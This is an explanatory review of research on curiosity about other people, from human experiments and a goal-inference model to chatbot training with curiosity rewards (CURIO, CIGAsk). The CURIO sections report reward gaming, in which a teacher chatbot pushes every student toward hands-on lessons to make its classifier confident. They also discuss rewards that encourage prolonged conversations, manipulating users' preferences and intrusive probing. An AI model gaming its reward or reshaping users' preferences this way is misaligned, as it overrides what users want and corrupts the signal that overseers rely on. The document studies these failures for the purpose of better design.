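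Social curiosity and gossip differ more clearly in their correlations with other kinds of curiosity. People high in social curiosity were also somewhat more interested in ideas and how things work (r = 0.28), whereas gossip had almost no connection with that interest (r = 0.07). Adjusting for the imprecision of the two questionnaires raises the first correlation only to about 0.34. Social curiosity could still be just general curiosity applied to people, even though one might then expect a much higher correlation. Two people who enjoy learning equally may differ in what they find learnable, so that one studies engines and the other studies people.

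A questionnaire can't show whether people would give up anything to learn about others, or whether they want the knowledge for its own sake. Someone who enjoys hearing about colleagues may be curious about them, lonely, or hoping for a promotion, and may not know which. People also describe themselves favourably. In Hartung and Renner's survey, 60% rated themselves more curious than the average person and more than half rated themselves less gossipy. Observers who listened to conversations in public places found that about two-thirds involved gossip, but people asked about their own conversations put the figure below 30%. That gap may partly reflect different ideas of what counts as gossip.

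### News that is no use to the listener

Brain imaging avoids some of the problems with self-description. Watson and Platt (2008), in *Neuroethology of reward and decision making*, review studies in which seeing an attractive, smiling face activated parts of the human brain that respond to rewards such as money. These areas also respond to chocolate, music and funny cartoons, so activity there suggests that something is pleasant but doesn't show why.

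Reggev, Chowdhary and Mitchell, in *Confirmation of interpersonal expectations is intrinsically rewarding*, scanned 58 people in two experiments and found more activity in reward areas of the brain when information about a person matched what the viewer expected, for example from a stereotype. This is the opposite of a reward for prediction error, and it also differs from a reward for learning progress, since a confirmed expectation leaves little to learn. Such a reward would encourage a machine to seek evidence that confirmed its existing expectations about people.

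Economists have measured how much people will pay to learn about others. In *Social Preferences and Social Curiosity* (2018), players took turns contributing to a common fund and could pay to see what others had given. The researchers call this willingness to pay "social curiosity", but players may have wanted the information to help them decide how much to give, which would make their interest instrumental.

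Cutler, Apps and Lockwood (2024), in *Greater value of resolving uncertainty and positive outcomes*, removed that motive. They let adults choose whether to wait to learn about financial rewards for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Participants could not change the outcomes, so the knowledge had no practical use. In samples of 238 and 244 people, they chose to wait for news about the stranger 35% of the time, and for news about themselves 48% of the time in one sample and 45% in the other. Many of the second sample repeated the task a week later and made similar choices, so the task seems to measure a fairly stable trait without relying on how people describe themselves.

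Uncertainty made participants more willing to wait for news about both their own money and a stranger's, but it had less effect for the stranger's. This fits a general desire for information that is weaker when the information concerns someone else. But participants were also more willing to wait for good news than for bad, even about the stranger. If they had valued only the information, they would have been equally willing to wait for good and bad news that resolved the same uncertainty, so some may also have enjoyed hearing that a stranger had done well.

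## Adults who watched others only when it paid

The news about strangers in Cutler and colleagues' study was of no use to the participants. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite situation, a game in which adults could often reach their goal more efficiently by watching other characters but incurred a penalty for every look. If their interest in the characters was instrumental, they should have watched only when the information was worth more than the penalty.

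### The treasure game

The player moves a red character around a 12-by-11 grid to reach a particular treasure chest. Coloured barriers block some chests, and the player needs an amulet of the same colour to pass a barrier. Only one wizard of each colour holds the amulet, and the player doesn't know which. At least one computer-controlled character is also trying to reach a chest. The player can see where this character is but not what it is looking for. Most of these characters are experts, which go straight to the right wizard if they need an amulet.

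On each turn, the player either moves one square or watches one character. The watched character takes a step while everyone else stands still, so the player misses nothing by looking away. Moving uses 3 points, visiting a wizard 5 and watching 1. Players start each of ten maps with at least 20 more points than the best possible route requires, and leftover points count towards a bonus of up to two dollars. The characters cannot take anything the player needs, so they matter only as sources of information.

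Ying and colleagues ran four experiments with 298 players in total. The first had one expert and one chest. The second had three chests, so the player also had to work out which one the expert wanted. The third added another expert, so the player had to choose whom to watch. In the fourth, a novice replaced one of the experts, trying the nearest wizard first and continuing until it found the amulet. Players knew which character was the novice.

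### Inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Following a friend to a restaurant helps only if she is hungry and knows where to eat. Similarly, following an expert helps the player only if the expert needs the same amulet. The player therefore has to infer both what a character wants and what it believes.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed a way to infer people's goals from their actions. A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it. An observer can reverse this process by asking what an efficient person would do for each possible goal, then favouring the goals that make the observed actions likely.

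In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also studied how people infer beliefs. In one of their animations, a student walks past a Korean food truck to check a parking space behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it round the corner, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

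Across 73 such scenes, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements of what the student wanted and at 0.78 with their judgements of what he believed. A simple rule based on which way he moved did about as well on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, people could not see the food carts and had to locate them from the walker's route. The model matched their answers much better than the simple rule did (0.91 against 0.61). To find a cart, these observers reasoned about what someone else had seen, much as players of the treasure game do to find an amulet.

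Ying and colleagues call their account of the players the Rational Mentalizing model. It starts with the probability that a character will take a given action, if it has a particular goal and belief:

P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by way of that action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how reliably the character takes the cheapest route. Ying and colleagues set β to 0.5. A step in the wrong direction wastes two moves, or 6 points, so the character is e³, or about 20, times less likely to take it than a step in the right direction. Bayes' rule then turns the actions so far into probabilities for each combination of goal and belief:

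P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(action 1 | goal, belief) × P(action 2 | goal, belief) × …

An expert's belief about the amulet is always correct, so a player who learns what the expert believes also learns where the amulet is. The program updates these probabilities with a method from *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). The method models people as planning only some way ahead, which lets it account for backtracking and mistakes. The treasure game has so few combinations that the program checks them all.

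### When another look is worth a point

The model next simulates what further watching would reveal. For each combination i, which has probability p_i, it plays the character's route forward and finds two numbers. T_i is how many more looks it would take to narrow the wizards down to one, or to show that the combination is wrong. C_i is what the player's own journey would cost after that. With a look costing 1 point:

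expected cost of watching = Σ_i p_i (1 × T_i + C_i)

If this is less than the cost of acting now, the player watches for one step, updates the probabilities and repeats the comparison. When there are several characters, the player watches the one with the lowest expected cost.

In an example with invented distances, a player needs a blue amulet, and two blue wizards stand 5 squares away in opposite directions, each 8 squares from the chest. A player who knows which wizard to visit spends 15 + 5 + 24 = 44 points. A player who has to visit both spends 15 + 5 + 30 + 5 + 24 = 79 points, and the model uses this total for acting now. An expert nearby is equally likely to want the blue chest or a chest with no barrier.

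| What the expert wants | Probability | Looks needed | Cost of the journey afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blue chest | 0.5 | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| The open chest | 0.5 | 2 | 79 | 81 |

The player expects to lose 64.5 points by watching, well below 79, so it watches. Suppose that on its second step the expert turns towards the open chest. This step is 20 times as likely if the expert wants that chest, so the probability that it does rises from 50% to 95%. The model drops any possibility below 10%, so the player has nothing useful left to learn by watching and sets off.

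Watching the expert can be the worse choice when a wrong guess loses few points. If visiting the second wizard lost the player only 8 more points, and the expert needed ten steps to reveal the right wizard, the player would lose 52 points by acting now and an average of 54 by watching. The player should then ignore the expert from the start.

### How closely players followed the model

Ying and colleagues set the model's parameters in advance rather than fitting them to the players' data. They tested the model and three reduced versions against the average number of looks players took on each map. The table gives the correlations, with separate figures for the two characters in the later experiments.

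| Model | One expert, one chest | One expert, three chests | Two experts | Expert and novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Mentalizing | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.95 |
| Rational Observer | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.57, 0.33 |
| Naive Observer | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.24, −0.41 |
| Mentalizing Observer | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.23 |

A model's predictions can correlate highly with people's looking even when it predicts far too many looks on every map. The concordance coefficient also penalises this error. Across all four experiments, it was 0.89 for the full model and at most 0.21 for the others.

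The Mentalizing Observer infers goals and beliefs, and it watches for as long as a character might reveal something about the amulet, regardless of the time or effort involved. On three maps in the first experiment, the player started so close to the wizards that asking them was easier than watching. People hardly watched at all there, but the model kept watching. Its behaviour resembles that of a learner rewarded only for information about the amulet, so its poor fit suggests that players did not watch merely because there was something to learn.

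The Rational Observer weighs costs but has no idea what the character wants. It decides once, at the start, whether to watch until the character reaches a wizard. It therefore can't stop early when the route gives the answer away, or when the character is clearly going somewhere else. The Naive Observer always watches until an expert visits a wizard, and it ignores novices. (Its correlation of −0.41 for the novice is puzzling, because a model that never watches the novice makes the same prediction for every map, and a constant can't correlate with anything.)

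Players' choices about when to watch the novice also suggest that people don't simply watch whoever knows most. Players could not see whether a wizard had given the novice an amulet, but they could see whether it then went to another wizard or headed for its chest. When a map had few wizards and the novice was beside one, its next move soon showed where to get an amulet, and players watched it. When a map had many wizards, one visit ruled out very few of them, and players watched the expert instead.

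*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the game, in which the model's correlation with 206 players was 0.83. Players watched for 2.9 steps on one map, and for 7.0 when the experimenters added two more blue wizards. When players needed a red amulet and there was only one red wizard, most did not watch at all. On another map, they stopped watching after about four steps, once it was clear that the expert was heading for a chest unrelated to theirs.

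### Watching more than the model predicts

Much of people's attention to others may therefore be instrumental. A desire for points explains most of the variation in how much the players watched the characters, even though their reasoning about the characters' minds looks like social interest.

A foraging study offers weaker evidence for the same view. In Wu, Deffner and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, 128 adults searched for hidden rewards in the video game Minecraft, alone and in groups of four. On some fields the rewards were clustered, so one player's find meant more were probably nearby. On the other fields the rewards were scattered at random, and players kept one another in view slightly less than chance would predict. But the difference was barely distinguishable from zero, and players may have been looking for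 untouched ground because they were competing for the same rewards. They also didn't keep one another in view more than chance would predict on the clustered fields, where it could have helped them.

In all four experiments, players of the treasure game watched others somewhat more than the Rational Mentalizing model predicts. The excess was largest where the model predicts watching only one character, because players occasionally checked on the other. Ying and colleagues suggest that players might have been curious, unsure of their inferences, or a little erratic in their choices.

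Caution could explain much of the extra watching. When two wizards are equally likely to have the amulet, a single step towards one of them raises that wizard's probability to just over 95%, the level at which the model treats the matter as settled. A person might watch for another step or two in case the character had made a mistake, as Ying and colleagues proposed in 2025. However, the model also exaggerates the value of watching, because it assumes that a player who acts now will visit every wizard who might have the amulet, while a real player would stop at the right one. People watched even more than this exaggerated value would justify. Since caution widens the gap between people and the model and the exaggeration narrows it, the size of the gap is a poor measure of curiosity.

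The game was also badly suited to detecting an intrinsic interest in others. Players had a goal from the start and could not watch without giving up part of their bonus. They had nothing to discover about the characters beyond a destination and, for the novice, a few wizards to try. Ying and colleagues also excluded 23 people with unusually low scores, which was a sensible way to remove careless players but could also have removed anybody who spent points on watching for fun. None of the four models included a reward for curiosity, so the comparison shows that players weighed costs and inferred goals but does not rule out that they were also curious.

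When people have no task, they can show interests that they could not show in this game. Children and chimpanzees opened boxes to watch others interact. In *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, adults who could choose whom to learn about preferred very good or very bad people to average ones.

People may also keep watching when it hurts their performance. In Son and Yoo (2026), *Selective observation following betrayal shapes the social inference landscape*, adults used a joystick to chase a fleeing target alongside a computer-controlled opponent. When an opponent that had seemed helpful began to get in the way, players looked at it more, and the further they looked from their own character, the worse they steered and the less they earned. The looking may still have been useful, because betrayals came in runs of about 20 rounds and players had to decide before each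 round whether to speed the opponent up or slow it down, which depended on how far they could trust it. But after a betrayal, players thought the opponent more competitive than its behaviour warranted, and the longer they had looked at it, the more they overestimated its competitiveness.

A small change to the treasure game would test for intrinsic interest. The experimenters could first tell players which wizard has the amulet and still let them pay to watch. But players who did so might not be interested in people, because people often want to know about future events they cannot change, as Embrey, Li and colleagues (2024) discuss in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*. The experimenters would therefore also need to offer an equally unpredictable object to watch.

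A machine with only the Rational Mentalizing rule would ignore someone whose goals had no bearing on its own, as would a chatbot rewarded only for questions whose answers help it do its job. If the machine also planned for later encounters, it would have reason to learn about more people, because knowing what someone likes may become useful later. In the model, each map is independent, so there is no value in getting to know a character for future maps. People do meet again, so it is hard to tell outside a laboratory whether someone who studies a neighbour is curious or is learning something that may be useful one day.

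## A chatbot rewarded for learning about its user

A chatbot that has to recommend an exercise plan to a stranger is in much the same position as a player in the treasure game, because it can either act on its first guess or spend a few turns finding out more. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does little to encourage finding out more. Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with that model. In a conversation of several turns, the score often comes only at the end. A good question in the second turn may earn nothing until the tenth, which makes it hard to determine during training which turns deserved the credit. If most users in the training data like the same thing, the chatbot can also score fairly well by treating everybody as a member of the majority.

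Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced CURIO (Curiosity-driven User-modeling Reward as Intrinsic Objective) in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. The method adds a reward at every turn for learning about the user. Natasha Jaques, one of the team, had earlier worked on the reward for influencing other agents. CURIO raises the same worry as that reward, that it might be easier for the learner to change people than to understand them.

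### A belief about a hidden type

CURIO assumes that every user belongs to one of a fixed set of types. In a teaching task, for example, some students prefer to learn through stories and others through hands-on activities. The chatbot never sees the user's type, which affects how the user replies and what the user values, and which stays the same throughout the conversation.

Training involves four language models: the chatbot, a model that simulates the user, a reward model that scores the whole conversation at the end, and a user model. The user model is a classifier that takes the conversation so far and gives a probability for each user type. These probabilities make up the belief, written b_t at turn t. Depending on the task, Wan and colleagues either trained the classifier beforehand or prompted an existing language model to act as one. They kept it frozen while the chatbot trained.

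CURIO's classifier is frozen, so it does not get better at inferring users' types from one conversation to the next. Only its estimate of the current user improves, as the conversation supplies evidence. The reward therefore runs out within a conversation and starts afresh with the next person. This is a narrower kind of learning than that of Kim and colleagues' agent, whose world model got better at predicting chases. The chatbot does learn a lasting skill, which is how to get people to reveal their type.

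To turn a belief into a reward, CURIO first gives the belief a score, known as a potential and written Φ. With u* standing for the user's true type, there are three versions:

- **Accuracy:** Φ = b(u*), the probability that the classifier gives to the true type.
- **Log accuracy:** Φ = log b(u*), which falls steeply as that probability approaches zero.
- **Negative entropy:** Φ = Σ_u b(u) log b(u), which is highest when the classifier is certain, whether or not it is right.

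Accuracy and log accuracy can only be calculated by someone who knows the true type. The experimenters do, because they assign a type to each simulated user. Negative entropy needs no such knowledge, which would make it much easier to use with real people. The chatbot's reward for a turn is the change in the score:

reward = γ Φ(b_{t+1}) − Φ(b_t)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. (It is unrelated to the γ in γ-Progress.) If γ is 1, the reward is the rise in the score.

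### Rewarding a rise and rewarding a level

Suppose there are two types of student, and the classifier initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the true one. The chatbot asks a good question, and the probability rises to 0.9. It is still 0.9 after the next turn. If γ is 1, the accuracy difference gives the chatbot a reward of 0.4 for the question and nothing for the next turn.

A designer might instead reward the level of the belief, for instance the amount by which it exceeds 0.5, the value for a blind guess. The chatbot then receives 0.4 for the question and 0.4 for each later turn. After ten turns its total is 4.0, compared with 0.4 under the difference reward. It has learned no more about the student, but this reward gives it an incentive to prolong the conversation.

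The table extends the example to cases where the classifier is wrong. Logarithms are to base 2, so the log accuracy, entropy and information-gain columns are in bits.

| Belief in the true type | Accuracy difference | Log accuracy difference | Negative entropy difference | Information gain | Accuracy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
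| 0.5 → 0.1 | −0.40 | −2.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 → 0.1 | −0.80 | −3.17 | 0.00 | 2.54 | −0.40 |

In the third row, the classifier becomes 90% sure of the wrong type. If the reward is the accuracy difference, the chatbot loses 0.4. If the reward is information gain, the measure that Poli and colleagues used with infants, the chatbot receives as much as it would for leading the classifier to the right type, because information gain measures only how far the probabilities moved. The fall in entropy also rewards both outcomes equally. Neither information gain nor the fall in entropy gives the chatbot an incentive to make the classifier right.

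The last row shows another problem with information gain. When the classifier switches from near-certainty about one type to near-certainty about the other, the chatbot earns 2.54 bits, and it would earn another 2.54 if the classifier switched back. The chatbot could keep earning reward by sending contradictory signals. The entropy difference gives no reward for such a switch, because the classifier is as certain after it as before.

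Log accuracy penalizes errors more heavily than plain accuracy does. In the table, moving the classifier from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.85 bits, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.1 loses 2.32 bits. Under plain accuracy, the gain and the loss would be the same size. A chatbot with this reward should tend to avoid risking a false impression of the user, even when a guess would probably be right.

### What the shaping theorem guarantees

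Adding rewards to speed up training is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong if the learner learns to pursue the extra reward instead of the task. In theory, CURIO's difference rewards avoid this problem because they belong to a family of rewards that preserves the best policies. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out the theorem that adding a reward of the form γΦ(next) − Φ(now) doesn't change which policies are best. Most intrinsic rewards lack this form, so they may change which policy is best.

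The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a conversation of N turns, the discounted total is

Σ_t γ^t [γ Φ(b_{t+1}) − Φ(b_t)] = γ^N Φ(b_N) − Φ(b_0)

because each turn adds a term that the next turn takes away. If the conversation never ended, γ were below 1 and the scores stayed within bounds, the first term on the right would shrink to zero. All that remained would be −Φ(b_0), which depends only on what the classifier believed before the chatbot said anything. Every strategy would gain or lose the same amount, and their order would stay as the task reward had it.

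The theorem originally applied to a learner that can see the true state of its surroundings, but a chatbot can't see its user's type. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to scores based on beliefs, which CURIO needs. They also pointed out a difficulty with episodes that end after a limited time, as conversations do, because the term γ^N Φ(b_N) doesn't disappear. In the example with γ at 1, the chatbot that asked a good question finishes 0.4 ahead of one that learned nothing, so it has an incentive to end the conversation well informed.

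The remedy is to set the last score to zero. If the tutor's conversation ends with a belief of 0.9, the final step subtracts 0.9 from its reward, and its total is −0.5 however much it learned. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a similar method as waiting until the last step and subtracting all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated. The earlier rewards can still be useful during training, because the learner can promptly see from them which of its questions worked.

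With that correction, this kind of curiosity adds no lasting goal. A perfectly trained chatbot would ask about its user only as far as the answers raised its score on the task, so its interest would be instrumental, even though an intrinsic reward had helped that interest develop. The guarantee, which the level reward lacks, also removes the incentive to prolong the conversation. With a discount factor of 0.95, a tutor that stays at a belief of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.045 each turn, since 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.045.

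Small changes to the formula can break the guarantee. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its belief shifts towards the right answer but don't penalize it when its belief shifts away. A model could in principle gain reward by losing confidence in that answer and regaining it, although their small penalty for each turn works against this.

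The theorem is about the best possible policy, which no language model reaches in training. It doesn't predict what a chatbot will do after limited training.

### Exercise advice for strangers

Wan and colleagues tested CURIO on two tasks with simulated users. In the first, the chatbot acts as a health adviser, talking with a user for several turns and then recommending one exercise strategy. The task reward depends on whether that strategy is the right one for the user's profile, so the chatbot has to learn about the user to choose well.

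Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot recommended the right strategy 54% of the time. Ordinary multi-turn RLHF raised this to 68.5%, and the best version of CURIO raised it to 87.5%. This comparison slightly overstates CURIO's advantage, because 87.5% is the highest figure among several rewards.

The ordinary chatbot did noticeably worse with new users than with users from its training. Wan and colleagues suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and strategies. For example, if a runner in the training data had a certain job and needed strength training, the chatbot might recommend strength training to the next person with that job. CURIO's chatbot earned its reward by asking questions that distinguished one type of user from another, and these questions work just as well with new users.

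We would expect this from the shaping theorem. Both chatbots had the same incentive to learn about the user, because neither could reliably succeed otherwise, but the one with the curiosity reward learned how to do so sooner.

### Better personalisation in a lesson

In the second task, the chatbot teaches a topic to a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. Adapting to the student helps, but a good lesson also has to be clear and coherent. A separate language model, Google's Gemini, compared pairs of lessons, one from a CURIO chatbot and one from a chatbot with ordinary training. It judged which lesson suited the student better and, separately, which was the better conversation. A score of 50% would mean the two chatbots were equally good.

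| CURIO reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | about 75% | about 40% |
| Log accuracy difference | about 74% | about 57.5% |

The two rewards made the chatbot equally good at adapting, but only log accuracy did so without harming the conversation. Wan and colleagues found that it produced significantly better conversation quality than ordinary training and every other intrinsic reward they tried, possibly because it heavily penalizes false impressions of the user. A tutor that keeps using the wrong style loses more reward under log accuracy, so training may make it more responsive to what the student says. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two rewards also differ in overall size, which affects how much weight the rest of the lesson gets in training.

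Rewarding the level of accuracy also improved personalisation, but it led to longer conversations, as expected from the arithmetic. A company that charges by use or measures success by minutes of engagement might not see the extra length as a problem. The difference rewards generally harmed conversation quality less than the other rewards did.

The theorem fits the teaching results less well than the exercise results. In the teaching task, the reward model scored lessons without considering the student's type. If the difference rewards leave the best policy unchanged, they should not produce any lasting adaptation to the student beyond what the reward model already scores highly. Yet the chatbots trained with difference rewards adapted much more than the one with ordinary training.

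There are at least three possible explanations. The reward model may have favoured lessons in which the student sounded satisfied, which would indirectly reward adaptation. Because the conversations were finite, the curiosity reward may not have fully cancelled out by the end. Or training may have stopped well short of the best policy, in which case the extra adaptation would have faded with more training. Training for much longer would test this last explanation by showing whether the advantage shrinks.

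A designer who worries that curiosity will distort a chatbot's aims should want the guarantee to hold. But if the designer wants the chatbot to adapt to people, and the only task reward ignores their differences, then either the guarantee has to fail or the designer has to put those differences into the task reward.

### The teacher that insisted on hands-on lessons

The teacher trained with entropy rewards did very well with one type of student and badly with the other. When a student said they preferred stories, the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and attribute it to a policy that pushes the classifier to assign every student to one type.

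The third row of the table shows why this works. A teacher with an entropy reward gets the same reward whether the classifier is confident in the right type or the wrong one. The classifier's input includes the teacher's own turns, so a lesson full of building projects can make any student look hands-on. Finding out what each student wants takes skill. It is easier to give every student the same lesson, clearly aimed at one type, and this makes the classifier confident every time.

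With the accuracy rewards, this trick lowers the teacher's reward whenever the student is of the other type. Wan and colleagues report that basing the reward on the student's true type solved the problem. A similar problem arose in ordinary training, where the chatbot with no curiosity reward settled on a style it called "role-playing video", which the reward model scored highly even though it was not one of the students' real preferences.

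In these experiments, the teacher misled the classifier but could not turn a student who preferred stories into one who preferred building projects, because the student's type was fixed. Real people's preferences can change more easily. A student who hears for a month that hands-on work suits them may come to believe it, and a user who receives only one kind of recommendation may stop asking for anything else. A chatbot that is rewarded more when its users are easy to classify could therefore increase its reward by making their preferences simpler, and the classifier's certainty about them would then be justified.

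Grounding the reward in the truth protects against this only if the truth comes from a source the chatbot can't influence. Suppose a company labels each real user by asking, after the conversation, which style they preferred. If the chatbot has talked a user into one style, the label will match that style, and even the accuracy reward will reward the persuasion. Asking before the conversation prevents this, but then the chatbot gets no reward for noticing a genuine change of mind, since CURIO treats user types as fixed. A designer would need a way to distinguish a student who has discovered a new interest from one who has given in to persuasion.

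### Simulated users and real ones

CURIO's users were simulated by language models, and its chatbots were small models from Google's Gemma family. A simulated student has one preference that matters, is willing to discuss it, and never gets bored or leaves the conversation. Questions that reveal this student's preference may not work on a person who is in a hurry or doesn't know what they like.

Later studies of other assistants show that whether training helps people can depend on the choice of simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model told to act like a human, and another with a model fine-tuned on what people typed in a large collection of chatbot conversations.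 Then 283 people compared the results.

The assistant trained with the role-player was no better than one without this training, winning 51% of comparisons against it. Its scores with the role-player had risen during training, but the improvement did not carry over to humans. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons against the one without this training and 57% against the one trained with the role-player.

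More realistic role-playing helped somewhat on a benchmark of real users' requests. An assistant trained with simulated users who had varied personas, such as an impatient one, beat the untrained assistant 61% of the time, compared with 55% for plain role-playing and 68% for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over plain role-playing was greatest in creative writing and editing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding, where there is usually a correct answer. Personalised teaching and advice are closer to creative writing and editing, so an unrealistic simulated user could harm CURIO more than most methods.

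*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully. Overly agreeable simulated users are a particular problem for a chatbot that learns by asking questions, because the chatbot will rarely learn that a question was unwelcome.

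Neither study tested CURIO, so they don't show that its improvements would vanish with real users. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-players also did worse when paired with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with that simulator did well with role-players it hadn't been trained with. Pairing a CURIO chatbot with an unfamiliar simulator would therefore be an easy first test before a trial with people.

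A more realistic simulator would make CURIO's reward harder to calculate, because records of real conversations don't label each person's learning style. Suh and colleagues had a similar problem with users' goals, so they used a language model to infer the goal from each recorded conversation. They gave it to the simulator and to the models that scored the assistant, but not to the assistant. CURIO could use such an inferred goal or preference as the hidden type. The chatbot would then learn to match another model's inference about the user, and any bias in that inference would become part of the reward.

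### Questions that people welcome

A chatbot that asks informative questions may still ask more of them than people want. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people messages from users, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, a routine question about the task, and a "curious" question that invited the user to think further. Across 230 judgements, participants mostly preferred the direct answer and found it more natural. But they more often chose the curious question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic.

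These curious questions differ from the ones that CURIO rewards. "What assumptions are you making?" is meant to help the user think, and it may tell the chatbot little about who the user is. "Do you have any old injuries?" tells the chatbot about the user but does little to help the user think. Borah and colleagues would probably class it as a request for context, which they count as a routine question. Still, their study suggests that asking more questions doesn't necessarily improve a conversation. They counted a curious question as useful if people said that it made them curious, that some follow-up was appropriate, and that it was neither annoying nor unsafe. Participants agreed that 18 of 93 questions were useful and 39 were not, and they were divided on the rest.

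People were most open to questions when the user wanted advice on a dilemma or help with creative work or framing research, and least open when the user wanted an explanation. CURIO's reward for a revealing answer is the same whether the user was glad to be asked or found the question tiresome, unless the task reward reflects the difference. A fixed penalty for each question would discourage idle ones, but it would apply equally to a question that a worried user had been hoping for.

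Privacy is a harder problem because the most revealing question is often the most intrusive. Borah and colleagues list requests for personal details as problematic, and they warn against using their work to prolong conversations or probe users repeatedly. In CURIO, the designer chooses the user types, which limits what the chatbot is rewarded for learning. A tutor rewarded for identifying a student's learning style gets no reward for discovering the student's religion, unless religion happens to predict learning style in the training data. The same is true of age, health and income.

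The chatbot can also be rewarded without the user answering a question. A detail that the user lets slip changes the belief about them as much as one they offer knowingly. A designer could have the classifier ignore sensitive details, so that learning them brought no reward, but would first have to decide which details are sensitive. That depends on the conversation. For example, an old knee injury is private medical information in a history lesson, but an exercise adviser ought to ask about it before anything else.

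## Chatbots rewarded only for questions that help

CURIO rewards a chatbot for knowing the user's type, whether or not that knowledge is useful. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) instead reward a clarifying question only if the user's reply makes the right answer easier to find. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a language model to answer questions, some of which leave out essential information.

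In one example, a user looking at a table from a company's accounts asks for the "operating loss carryforward", a tax figure with different amounts for 2018 and 2019. A model without this training asks for more context, the user repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is the end of 2019, and gives the right amount.

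### Scoring a reply by what it adds

During training, OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the user. It knows what the user meant, but its instructions are to reveal no figures, to answer only the one point the chatbot asked about, and to push back if the question is vague. After each reply, a frozen copy of the language model estimates how likely the right answer is, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

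information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiply it by 0.3, so the chatbot's reward is about 0.18. The reward is zero if the reply doesn't change the probability.

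CIGAsk's formula resembles CURIO's log accuracy reward, with the right answer in place of the user's type. CURIO's teacher learned to influence the classifier through its own lessons. CIGAsk offers some protection against this because the chatbot's question appears in both versions of the conversation, so most of the question's direct effect on the estimate cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the user's words.

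The reward does not have the form that would guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Losses are capped at 0.5 and gains at 2.0, so a chatbot could in principle gain reward from a reply that badly misleads the frozen model, followed by one that corrects it. The maximum of three questions per conversation leaves little room for this.

Rewarding a chatbot for information gain alone does little to stop it from asking for clarification when the user's question is already clear. At the end of the conversation, Li and colleagues therefore add a second reward that depends on whether the dataset labels the user's question as ambiguous.

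| User's question | Chatbot asked something | Chatbot answered at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The penalty for asking about a question that is already clear has the same purpose as the penalty for looking in the treasure game, but its size is the same whether the chatbot asks one question or three. The chatbot also earns a reward for the quality of its final answer.

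### Asking at the right time

Li and colleagues tested the method mainly on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The answer score measures how much the words of the chatbot's answer overlap with those of the right answer, with 1 being a perfect match. Every row of the table uses the same underlying model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
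|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses, with a prompt | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitates example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the ambiguity reward | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

A model that chose when to ask, guided only by a prompt, asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. The last two rows suggest that the ambiguity reward mostly teaches the chatbot when to ask and the information gain teaches it what to ask. The division was sharper in a 3-billion-parameter version, which asked roughly as often without the information gain but scored close to zero on its answers after asking. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

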